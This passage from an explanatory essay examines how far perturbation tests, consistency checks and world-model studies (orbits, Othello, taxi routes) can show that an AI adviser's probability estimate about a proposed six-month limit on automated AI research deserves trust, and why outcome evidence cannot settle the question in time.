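An adviser that only recites will occasionally pass by luck. One with the right model sometimes fails, perhaps because a variant changed more than the tester intended. An adviser with a wrong model passes almost as often as one with the right model, for the reasons that A, B, C and D illustrate.

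The pass lowers the probability of recitation from 30% to 4%. The probability of a right model rises from 30% to 42%, but almost all of that increase comes from recitation becoming less likely. The odds of a right model against a wrong one barely change, from 0.75 to 0.79, and a wrong model is still the most likely of the three possibilities.

An adviser with a wrong model sometimes still recommends the better option. If advisers that recite or have a wrong model do so half the time, and advisers with the right model always do, a pass raises the chance that the recommendation is correct from 65% to 71%. That improvement is small for a decision of this size.

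Each further test of the same kind would add little evidence. A pass multiplies the odds of a right model against a wrong one by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so moving the odds from 0.75 to 3 would take 26 independent passes. The results would not be independent, because a wrong model that passes one set of tests is likely to pass the next for the same reason. A failure would have been much stronger evidence, raising the probability of recitation to 83% and cutting that of a right model to 5%.

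The official may disagree with the starting probabilities. If she thinks modern advisers rarely recite and lowers the probability of reciting to 5%, keeping the other two in proportion, a pass raises the probability of a right model only from 41% to 44%. She learns less from a pass the more she already trusted the adviser not to recite.

The pass rate for wrong models matters more. If only half of them passed, because the rest violated some expected relation, a pass would raise the odds to about 1.4. That is possible, although researchers have found wrong world models in trained systems that performed well. Shared errors make a pass weaker evidence. If they lowered the pass rate for right models to 0.70 and raised it for wrong ones to 0.95, a pass would reduce the odds from 0.75 to 0.55, and the official should trust the adviser's world model less after reading the report.

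### What a limited number of tests can certify

The examples so far have used advisers built to make a point. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask more generally when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a much larger set of tasks. In their setting, an evaluator sends questions to a model whose workings she cannot inspect, and a judge scores each answer. She must use the scores to estimate the model's average error in each of m *environments*, such as hospitals or countries, to within a margin ε.

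If the environments have nothing in common, she can do little better than test each one separately. In the proof, each environment is a single question, and the model's error rate on it is slightly above or slightly below one half, as if a separate coin toss had decided which. Results from 19 environments then contain no information about the twentieth. The number of tests must grow at least in proportion to m/ε², so this minimum doubles when the number of environments m doubles and quadruples when the margin ε is halved.

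Overlap between environments makes the task easier. If they draw on a shared pool of questions, the evaluator can use one answer for several environments at once, giving it more weight where that question is common. Wu and colleagues measure how well a set of tests covers an environment by comparing q(z), the probability of including question z in the tests, with p(z), its probability in the environment:

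χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) × [p(z)/q(z) − 1]²

They choose q to minimize the value for the environment that the tests cover worst. If that minimum is K and the accepted risk of missing the margin is δ, a number of tests proportional to (1 + K) × log(m/δ)/ε² is enough. For m unrelated questions, K is m − 1 and the evaluator gains nothing. If each environment uses half of a common pool, K is at most 1. At δ = 0.05, going from 10 such environments to 1,000 would then less than double the number of tests.

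The formula divides by q(z), so it has no finite value when overlap fails, meaning that the environment includes a question that never appears in the tests. The tester can ask the adviser about the six-month limit, but nobody can score the answer. She could use scored questions about past treaties instead, but similar questions do not count as overlap, so a score on a nuclear treaty contributes to the estimate for automated AI research only if she adds an assumption about how the adviser carries knowledge from one to the other.

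Wu and colleagues reach a more negative result for rule-like capabilities, where the claim is about correctness on every case rather than on average. One such claim is "This adviser responds correctly to any version of an arms control proposal." A proposal with 40 yes-or-no facts has about 1.1 trillion versions. One model might get them all right, while another fails on a single block of 200,001 consecutive versions at a random place in the list. An evaluator who can score 1.3 million answers, choosing each question however she likes, will still miss the block at least three times in four. When she misses it, both models will have perfect records, and she will have no way to estimate the number of errors to within 100,000. The faulty model can be simple, since it only has to check whether a version lies between two points in the list.

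All of these results concern an evaluator who can score answers. The tester of the six-month limit cannot, but she can use the same framework if she counts a pair of answers as an error when it violates the expected relation. With enough variants, she could certify how often an adviser's answers satisfy the relation across variants of that kind, and advisers A and B would both earn the certificate.

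### Whether real models are as bad as the worst case

The impossibility result depends on errors falling in cases the evaluator doesn't test, and nobody trains an adviser to err that way. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some models have a structure that makes errors easy to find. Their example is the *parity function*, which indicates whether an odd number of switches in a fixed subset are on. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all possible settings, so ten random tests with known answers would expose a wrong one more than 99.9% of the time. A short test would also find an adviser's errors if they were spread this evenly.

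This is a good reply to anyone who cites the theorem as a reason to suspect a particular adviser of a hidden flaw. But the claim then rests on an assumption about the adviser as well as on the tests, and a test report should state that assumption.

The reply does not help with A and B, because neither has an error that appears only in rare cases far from the original question. If B is wrong, it is wrong about the original question and every variant in the table. If the tester knew the true probability for even one of these questions, she could expose the error by comparing it with B's answer.

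Parity functions also illustrate this. Reversing every answer of a correct parity function makes it wrong for every setting of the switches. Flipping a switch in the subset still changes the answer, and flipping any other switch still doesn't, so the reversed function passes every sensitivity and invariance test that the correct one passes. Scored tests are more informative when a model is orderly, but the tester still has no known correct answers to score it against.

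### Whether good performance requires a causal model

A stronger objection is that an adviser that passes a perturbation test must have learned a correct causal model. According to a group of theorems, an agent that performs well when its circumstances change must have learned how its environment works. These theorems may seem to apply here because a perturbation test also involves changing the circumstances and observing the response.

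In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent whose benefit depends on its decision and the state of the environment. The agent's *regret* is the gap between its average benefit and the best average any strategy could achieve. Their theorem assumes that regret stays small under a large set of changes to the environment, each of which fixes or shifts the value of a variable, and under random mixtures of those changes. For almost all such environments, someone who knew what the agent would do in each case could then reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment, which is exact when regret is zero.

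The paper gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment that cured some diseases and caused side effects. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

The proof works rather like a long series of sensitivity tests. Richens and Everitt mix the changes in different proportions and look for the point at which the agent's best decision switches, as it did at S = 0.58 in the earlier example. From enough of these points they can calculate the probabilities in the causal model. But the points describe the environment only because the theorem assumes that the agent's decisions are close to the best available there. If an adviser's quality is unknown, its switching points describe how the adviser decides, and not necessarily the environment.

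The theorem has other conditions that matter less here, including that the agent knows what has changed and that its decision does not affect the environment. Signing an agreement would affect it, but Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to such decisions.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change their environment. The agent pursues goals made up of as many as n steps. Its failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent, so that it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best agent's probability of success. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, it is possible to extract an estimate of P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

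√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an agent that handles 50-step goals with a failure rate of 4%, the error on a transition with P = 0.5 is at most about ten percentage points. The result requires goals with more than one step, because an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action and still reveal nothing about these probabilities. Richens and colleagues also ran experiments in a simulated environment with 20 states and five possible actions. They recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

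The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole environment, that the probabilities do not change over time, and that every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers similar cases and requires good performance only on average. Even so, a government could not return to the state it was in before it signed, and automated research might change how fast the rival can advance.

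The extensions still require somebody to measure the agent's performance against what actually happens, and this is the requirement that matters most for the adviser. Nayebi's proof illustrates it with bets. Before acting, the agent bets either that an action will produce a certain result at most k times in n attempts or that it will do so more often. It then makes the attempts and wins or loses the bet. An agent that wins nearly as often as possible must have a fairly accurate idea of the probability. The tester can collect the adviser's bets on the six-month limit under a dozen different conditions, but she cannot settle any of them.

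Richens and colleagues also consider the case without that measurement, where an agent does well only according to its own model of the world. Their method still recovers a model, but it is the agent's own, which may not match reality. Similarly, a full enough set of answers would yield b = −2 from adviser A and b = −5 from adviser B. A pass can therefore support the claim that an adviser reasons from a stable model, which is stronger than the claim that it isn't reciting, but a pass gives no reason to prefer A's model to B's.

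Nayebi adds two limits. To perform well, an agent needs to learn only the distinctions that its tasks test, so an adviser may have learned nothing about secret laboratories if no task depended on them. Even a perfect model of each action's consequences is not, in general, enough to answer questions that compare two actions in the same circumstances.

The adviser's 62% is an answer to a question of that second kind, because it is the probability that accepting turns out better than refusing. Suppose each choice has a 50% chance of ending well. If both end well in exactly the same circumstances, accepting never turns out better. If one ends well exactly when the other ends badly, accepting turns out better half the time. So an adviser could know both 50% figures and still be far off on the number it gave the official.

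Richens and colleagues also use their theorem to argue that if it is not feasible to learn how an environment works, nothing can guarantee that an agent will do well at long tasks there. If nobody can yet learn how a limit on automated research would play out over several years, the adviser probably does not meet the condition the objection depends on.

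## Whether passing goes with being right where the right answer is known

How much the official should learn from a passing report depends on how often advisers with a wrong world model pass. Nobody can measure that rate on questions like the six-month limit, but on questions that events have settled, researchers can check whether the models that do best on such tests also give the most accurate answers.

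The best evidence in favour of the tests comes from *consistency checks*, which are closely related to perturbation tests. A consistency check tests whether answers to logically related questions can all be true together. Suppose the adviser gives a 62% chance that accepting leaves the country better off than refusing and, in a new conversation, a 50% chance that it does not. These add up to 112%, so the tester can tell that at least one is wrong by six points or more without knowing the true probability.

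*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using such checks on AI systems whose answers people cannot verify, and covered chess and forecasting. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave contradictory answers even on checks as simple as the one above. A larger study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025), compared the consistency of forecasts with their accuracy.

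### Measuring a contradiction by the profit it offers

A forecaster that trades on inconsistent probabilities can lose money whatever happens. Suppose the adviser will pay 62 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if accepting leaves the country better off, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it does not. A trader can sell the adviser both tickets for $1.12 and will have to pay out exactly $1, so the adviser loses 12 cents either way.

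If the prices never changed, she could repeat the trade forever, and even a tiny contradiction would offer unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a bookmaker whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a ticket from p₀ to p earns ln p − ln p₀ dollars if the ticket pays, and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) if it does not. Their *arbitrage measure* is the largest profit she can guarantee. When the forecaster gives probability a to a claim and b to its negation, the measure is

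V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

With a = 0.62 and b = 0.50, the trader does best by moving the prices to about 56 and 44 cents. If accepting leaves the country better off, she loses 10.0 cents on the first ticket and gains 11.5 on the second. If it does not, she gains 14.5 cents on the first and loses 13.0 on the second. Either way, she makes about 1.5 cents.

A set of answers fails the check if it guarantees the trader a profit of one cent or more. When two probabilities should add up to 100%, answers of 50% and 60% give the trader about one cent. The measure is stricter near certainty. Answers of 97% and 15% give the trader about five cents, although their total of 112% is only slightly higher.

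The researchers also used a *frequentist measure*, which allows for noise. Suppose a forecaster runs an accurate simulation of the world 400 times and reports how often an event happens. A contradiction counts as a failure only if it is larger than this forecaster's sampling error would plausibly produce.

### The questions and the forecasters

Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast future events, and used a language model to write 1,000 more from news articles. The events all took place between May and August 2024, after the training data of every model in the study ended, so the outcomes could not have been in that data.

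A language model then combined these questions into logically related sets. For example, it wrote "Will both P and Q happen?" from "Will P happen?" and "Will Q happen?" Another step removed sets in which the logical relation did not hold. The researchers also ranked pairs of questions by how relevant they were to each other, to avoid conditional questions about unrelated events, such as SpaceX's value if Sri Lanka grows more rice.

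The study tested versions of GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Some models answered directly, some reasoned in writing first, and some were tested both ways. Each combination of model and method counts as a separate forecaster. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of questions, 500 for each of ten checks. The expensive o1-preview answered only 50 per check.

The study measures accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 62% scores 0.14 if the event happens and 0.38 if it does not, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The study left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, because including some that were both inaccurate and inconsistent would have made the tests look better than they are.

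### How closely consistency went with accuracy

The table gives the correlation across forecasters between average inconsistency, by the arbitrage measure, and Brier score. Lower is better on both, so a correlation near 1 means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
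| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same figure | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "P and Q" fits within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" fits within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
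| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | The same with a third event | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the weighted average of P with and without Q | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined correlations are higher by the frequentist measure, at 0.85 for the website questions and 0.66 for the news questions. This is evidence for tests that don't require known outcomes, because ranking these forecasters by consistency alone would have given a fair idea of which were more accurate.

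The conditional check did best. For the six-month limit, P could be "the rival keeps to the limit" and Q "accepting leaves the country better off". If the adviser gives 70% for P and 80% for Q given P, it should give 56% for both, so an answer of 45% would fail.

The conditional check is informative perhaps partly because it is hard to pass with lazy answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

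Paraphrase is the only invariance test among the ten checks, so it is the closest to what the official's report contains. Its correlation with accuracy was moderate on the website questions and close to zero on the news questions. A sensitivity test changes the facts, and none of the ten does this because they all ask about the same world. The conditional check comes closest, because it compares an event's probability with its probability if something else were true.

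These correlations rest on few forecasters, with 14 for the website questions and 12 for the news questions in the plots of the combined results. If the 12 were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.49 would run from about −0.1 to 0.8. The true uncertainty is greater because several forecasters are the same model with and without written reasoning. The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 for individual checks, so it is probably partly due to luck, although the conditional check did well on both sets of questions and by both measures.

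Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that general ability explains part of the relationship, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The correlations were 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, somewhat below those for consistency. The checks therefore seem to provide some information that an ordinary exam doesn't, but with so few forecasters the difference could be due to chance.

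According to Paleka and colleagues, Raj and co-authors found in 2023 that consistency across paraphrases had little or no correlation with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception can repeat it however the question is worded, so a paraphrase test can miss it, just as a test can miss an error that the tester and the adviser share.

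### What happened when forecasts became more consistent

If consistency made forecasts accurate, removing contradictions should improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. Their program asked the model two logically related questions and replaced its answers with the consistent probabilities that the trader in the earlier example would choose. In that example, the adviser's 62% would become 56%.

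One adjustment does not make a forecaster fully consistent, because the program builds its answer to the related question from a different pair of questions. The researchers therefore repeated the adjustment up to four times. The results on the news questions after four rounds were as follows.

| Version of GPT-4o mini | Failed negation | Failed paraphrase | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 43% | 27% | 0.185 |
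| Adjusted for negation | 9% | 17% | 0.201 |
| Adjusted for paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 0.175 |
| Adjusted for both | 6% | 2% | 0.202 |
| Adjusted for expected evidence | 53% | 18% | 0.173 |

The version adjusted for both negation and paraphrase would have looked best in a report on those two checks, but it had the worst Brier score in the table. It also failed the conditional check 98% of the time, up from 88% before the adjustment. Paleka and colleagues conclude that their method did not reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on checks it did not target.

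Accuracy improved slightly in two cases. The paraphrase adjustment averages the log-odds of the model's answers to several wordings of a question, so some of the errors probably cancel out. An official could get the same benefit by averaging the adviser's answers to ten rewordings. But averaging would not help if all ten answers relied on the same wrong assumption about where the restricted research would go.

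### Consistency checks on conceptual questions

The 2024 forecasting questions concerned events that would soon either happen or not. A newer set of checks, ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), covers questions closer to the six-month limit. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Anthropic described it in August 2026. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) use "conceptual" for questions where evidence is limited, nobody can practically verify the answer, and people have to rely heavily on argument. They developed the benchmark because much of the work on reducing risks from advanced AI involves such questions.

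ACCoRD collects models' probabilities or preferences between options, then checks whether the answers are consistent. For example, a model must not give "A and B" a higher probability than A, even when the researchers put the two questions to separate copies of the model. Similarly, an adviser that prefers accepting the limit over refusing it, refusing over delaying, and delaying over accepting has no consistent ranking of the three options.

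Language models generated almost 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated process checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only these count towards a model's score. The hand check is sensible because a badly written constraint would penalise a model for a correct answer, as a bad variant does in a perturbation test.

A score of 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect consistency. In August 2026, the best models were still well below 100. Cooper and colleagues are very uncertain about when models will approach the maximum, so testers should still expect to find contradictions in advice about the AI transition. ACCoRD makes up 20% of their Conceptual Reasoning Index, which also measures how well models judge arguments.

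Cooper and colleagues argue that inconsistency on a set of questions is a good indicator that people should not, by default, trust a model's reasoning on them. The rule is reasonable because contradictory answers cannot all be right. In the example with 62% and 50%, the contradiction also sets a minimum for the error.

The rule does not work in reverse. Consistent answers put no limit on the error, as another pair of invented advisers shows.

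| | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rival keeps to the limit | 70% | 20% |
| Accepting is better, if the rival keeps to it | 80% | 80% |
| Accepting is better, if the rival cheats | 20% | 20% |
| Accepting is better overall | 62% | 32% |
| Advice | Accept | Refuse |

The first adviser's overall figure is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%, and the second's is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%. Both sets of answers satisfy the laws of probability, so both advisers would pass every consistency check on these questions. They disagree only about how likely the rival is to cheat, which a consistency check can't settle.

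### Why the correlation may not hold for the official's question

Paleka and colleagues hope the relationship between consistency and accuracy extends to more capable forecasters and longer time horizons, and it may. But the official has one adviser and one unprecedented question, and she can learn little about either from a correlation between the average scores of a dozen forecasters.

Suppose weak models are bad at both logic and facts, and strong models are good at both. Consistency and accuracy then rise together across models. But a single strong model may be as logical about automated AI research as about next month's elections, because the rule that "A and B" cannot be more likely than A applies to every subject. Its facts may still be accurate on the elections and poor on AI research. Consistency would then not distinguish that model's good forecasts from its bad ones.

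The correlations also varied between two sets of fairly ordinary questions about the same summer. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. The correlation for the conditional check was much more stable. Still, because changing the source of the questions can have this effect, we can't assume that a correlation will hold for questions unlike any in the study.

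The tester can at least measure consistency on the subject of the advice. Paleka and colleagues describe a preliminary method that generates questions related to a single starting question and measures contradictions among the answers. For the six-month limit, the related questions might be whether the rival will cheat, whether inspectors would notice and whether the limit will last. Contradictions would be a good reason to distrust the 62%. Finding none would show that the adviser's probabilities on this subject are consistent with each other, which an average over news questions cannot show.

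Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can see whether the models that were consistent years earlier were also accurate. Those results will still cover only questions that somebody could settle by the end of 2028.

Training a model to pass these checks could also weaken the correlation, because it can make the model more consistent without teaching it anything new about the world. In the 2024 study, nobody had deliberately made the forecasters consistent on the checks, so consistency could serve as a sign of general ability. The experiment with GPT-4o mini, which adjusted answers without retraining the model, shows how much consistency can rise without new knowledge. Paleka and colleagues warn about this risk and suggest using an adversary that keeps looking for new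 checks the model will fail. The official should therefore ask whether the developer used these tests, or similar ones, in training.

### A model that predicted orbits with the wrong law of gravity

Even if passing were strong evidence that an adviser predicts accurately, accurate predictions might not show that it has the right world model. The clearest evidence for this comes from models trained on systems whose rules researchers already know.

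Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions in solar systems that were not in its training data.

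Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well. He described them as ellipses but could not explain why planets followed them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from forces, using laws that also applied to problems other than orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's laws.

Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, tests how a model generalizes from only a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's motion depends entirely on its *state*, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers invented a quantity that depended only on the state, such as a planet's mass plus twice its velocity in one direction. They trained the model further on a small set of orbits labelled with this quantity and recorded its predictions for other orbits. They did this 100 times, starting again with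 a different quantity each time.

If the model reasons from the state, it should make similar predictions for two orbits in nearly the same state, whichever quantity it has just learned, and usually different predictions for two orbits in very different states. The researchers compared its results with those of an *oracle*, a simple model given the true state. The transformer did poorly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

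The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force itself, using examples of the correct forces. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance or the other mass. The same procedure recovered the correct law from the oracle in every sample.

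Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on records of games, and the networks' top-ranked moves were legal about 90% of the time or more. The probe then tested whether each network treated two games as the same when they led to the same board and as different when they didn't. For all five types, training on games made the networks worse at telling different boards apart. They tended to group boards that allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers asked one network to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the legal moves right, which is what its training task required.

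The networks also had to learn other facts about the board, such as which player had more pieces. Networks that did better on the probe tended to do better on these new tasks too.

### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and a partly different group had found a similar problem a year earlier, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained a model on turn-by-turn taxi journeys in New York. It nearly always gave directions a driver could follow, but the street map they reconstructed from its answers included streets that do not exist.

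The errors mattered when the researchers forced the model to take detours. It then had to find a new route from a place it would not have chosen, and it failed much more often. A detour is similar to a sensitivity test, since the tester changes the circumstances and watches the answer, so this study also shows that such changes can expose a wrong world model.

But the researchers could recognise a failure because they had a map of New York. If nobody had been able to check the model's new directions, they would have looked like a sensible response to the detour. The official has nothing comparable to check advice about what would happen under the six-month limit.

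### The 2026 reply

Some researchers concluded that the problem in the orbit study was how Vafa and colleagues had set up the model. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues changed three things in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) and got a different result.

Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the original model started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned only a rough map of space, which would make it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces. They replaced the bins with ordinary numerical coordinates.

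When the model predicted one position after another, small errors built up until planets fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to handle imperfect inputs.

Their third change limited the number of past positions in the model's input. In Newtonian mechanics, when the time steps are short, a planet's next position depends only on its current position and the one before it. A model given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

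Liu and colleagues looked for both types of calculation inside the trained models by testing how well a linear formula could recover the relevant quantities from the models' internal activity. A score of 1 means perfect recovery.

| Positions the model could see | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

So a transformer can learn something very close to Newton's forces if its design favors this. This undermines any claim that such networks must learn a patchwork of unrelated rules. The original failure was at least partly due to the design.

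Liu and colleagues did not repeat the original test in their reply, however. They used simpler orbits with a single time interval, and their linear readings show that the network contains information about forces. Vafa and colleagues had argued that this kind of reading cannot show which of several representations a model uses when it learns a new task. The reply would be stronger if the redesigned models had also passed the inductive bias probe.

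The more important result for someone judging an adviser by its answers is that the models that could see more of the past predicted orbits more accurately. A tester who chose the best predictor would have chosen a model based on ellipses over one based on forces. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. They knew to try two positions because they already knew Newton's laws. Nobody knows the corresponding laws for an agreement between rival states to slow down AI research, so nobody can design an adviser to learn them.

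### What carries over to advice

The orbit, Othello and taxi studies are tests of prediction, not perturbation tests of advice. Their models were small and learned from a single type of data. A large language model has been trained on physics textbooks and can write down Newton's law, so these studies don't show that the official's adviser has nonsensical beliefs about arms control.

Good answers on familiar cases need not come from the right world model, and that point does carry over. The orbit model would probably pass perturbation tests too, even though its answers about force were nonsense. A tester could rotate a solar system and check that the predicted orbit rotates with it, or put the planet in a smaller orbit around the same sun and check that it completes the orbit sooner. True orbits satisfy both relations, and the model's predictions were extremely close to true orbits, so they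 should satisfy both as well, as long as the new solar systems resemble those in training.

An adviser could be in a similar position if it had learned that arms agreements with good inspections usually last longer. That pattern might fit every treaty in its training data, as ellipses fit orbits, and lead to sensible answers on every variant the tester wrote. But the pattern would be unreliable if the six-month limit worked differently, for example because researchers can move software, unlike missile silos, to another country in minutes.

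The inductive bias probe uses the same logic as the two perturbation tests, but Vafa and colleagues could compare cases by their true state. Someone testing the six-month limit can compare cases only by the facts written into the question, and has to guess which of those facts matter.

She can still borrow one idea from the orbit study, where the model implied a different law of gravity for each sample. She could ask the adviser several questions that depend on the same background assumption, such as how much the limit would slow the rival's progress, how many researchers would move to secret projects, and how much computing power the rival would leave idle. If some answers imply that most of the restricted research would stop and others imply that most of it would continue elsewhere, the adviser has no single view, and the official should not rely on its 62%. This test could expose a patchwork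 of rules that the original tests missed. It would not separate adviser A from adviser B, because A would always assume that most of the research stops and B would always assume that most of it moves.

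## Why questions about the AI transition cannot be checked against outcomes in time

Advisers A and B gave 75% and 13% as the chance that accepting the six-month limit would leave the country better off. A record of outcomes would quickly show which adviser was more accurate. If two advisers disagreed that much about whether cargo ships would arrive on time, a port manager could compare a month of their forecasts with the actual arrivals, without knowing how either adviser reasoned. For routine advice, *outcome evidence*, which comes from comparing answers with what later happened, fills the gap that perturbation tests leave. The official cannot get this evidence about the six-month limit, for four reasons.

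### The decision comes first, and only one option happens

The port manager can ignore the forecasts for a month with little harm, but the government has to choose before it can see the effects, because the rival's offer will not stay open for the years it would take to learn how the limit affects the balance between the two countries. AI companies also replace their models every few months, so by the time anyone could check the 62% against the outcome, the official would probably be consulting a different model.

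Even years later, nobody could check the 62% directly, because it compares accepting the agreement with refusing it, and the government can do only one. Suppose it accepts, and after three years its lead has grown from three months to five. The limit may have held the rival back. But the rival may instead have had problems of its own, and the lead would have reached eight months without the limit, in which case accepting was a mistake. Medical researchers solve this problem by giving a treatment to randomly chosen patients and comparing them with the rest, but there is no large group of similar governments on which to try the agreement.

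### Past cases are few, and people dispute which ones count

When advisers disagree only slightly, it takes many cases to tell them apart. Suppose one adviser gives 62% for events of a certain kind, and is right about how often they happen, while another always answers 50%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the first adviser by 0.62/0.50, or 1.24, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.38/0.50, or 0.76. The odds take about 100 cases, on average, to reach 20 to 1. Advisers A and B disagree so much that, if A were right, about three comparable agreements would be enough to reach those odds.

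There are not even three past cases that everyone in this debate would accept as comparable. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of missiles, and inspectors from each side watched the other do it. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it. Someone who thinks AI research resembles missiles, because it needs large data centres that inspectors can find, will expect the six-month limit to hold, while others will expect cheating because they think a small team could carry on out of sight, as in biology. They can agree on what happened under both treaties and still disagree about which one is the precedent.

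### The action can change the relations behind the advice

The economist Robert Lucas described the fourth problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists at the time used large statistical models, fitted to past data, to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that the relations in these models partly reflected how people behaved under the old policies. People's choices depend on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change their behaviour and therefore the relations the economists had measured.

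One of his examples was the relation between inflation and unemployment. A simplified version, with invented numbers, is

u = 6 − 0.5 × (π − πᵉ)

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected, all in per cent. When prices rise faster than expected, firms mistake the rise for stronger demand and hire more workers. If people are used to inflation of 2%, a year of 4% inflation reduces unemployment from 6% to 5%. An economist who looked only at past inflation and unemployment might therefore advise the government to keep inflation at 4% permanently. But people would come to expect 4%, the term in brackets would fall to zero, and unemployment would return to 6%. The advice would fail because the government had followed it, however well the economist's model fit the old data.

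Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI raise the same difficulty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a finding that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, judging by public release dates. Chinese companies learn from American models, partly through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The article also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies' advantage in computing power would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. If that is right, holding American models back for an extra six months would also deprive Chinese companies of about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. An adviser that treated the seven-month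 gap as fixed might instead conclude that the delay would shrink it to one month.

A tester who asks for the rate of Chinese progress with and without the delay could catch an adviser that ignored the delay's effect on that rate, but not one that misjudged the size of the effect.

Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that a policy does not change, such as what people want and what technology allows. This is hard to do for the six-month limit, because the rival's leaders have reasons to hide what they want and automated AI research is meant to change what technology allows.

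### A good record would not prove the model right

Suppose an adviser did have a long record of accurate forecasts. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that such a record cannot *verify* a model of a natural system, or establish that it is true. They were concerned with computer models that governments use for decisions such as where to bury radioactive waste. Verification is possible in a *closed system*, such as arithmetic, where the rules specify everything that matters. The groundwater under a waste site is an *open system*, because geologists know its properties only from samples and may have left something out of the model that affects the flow.

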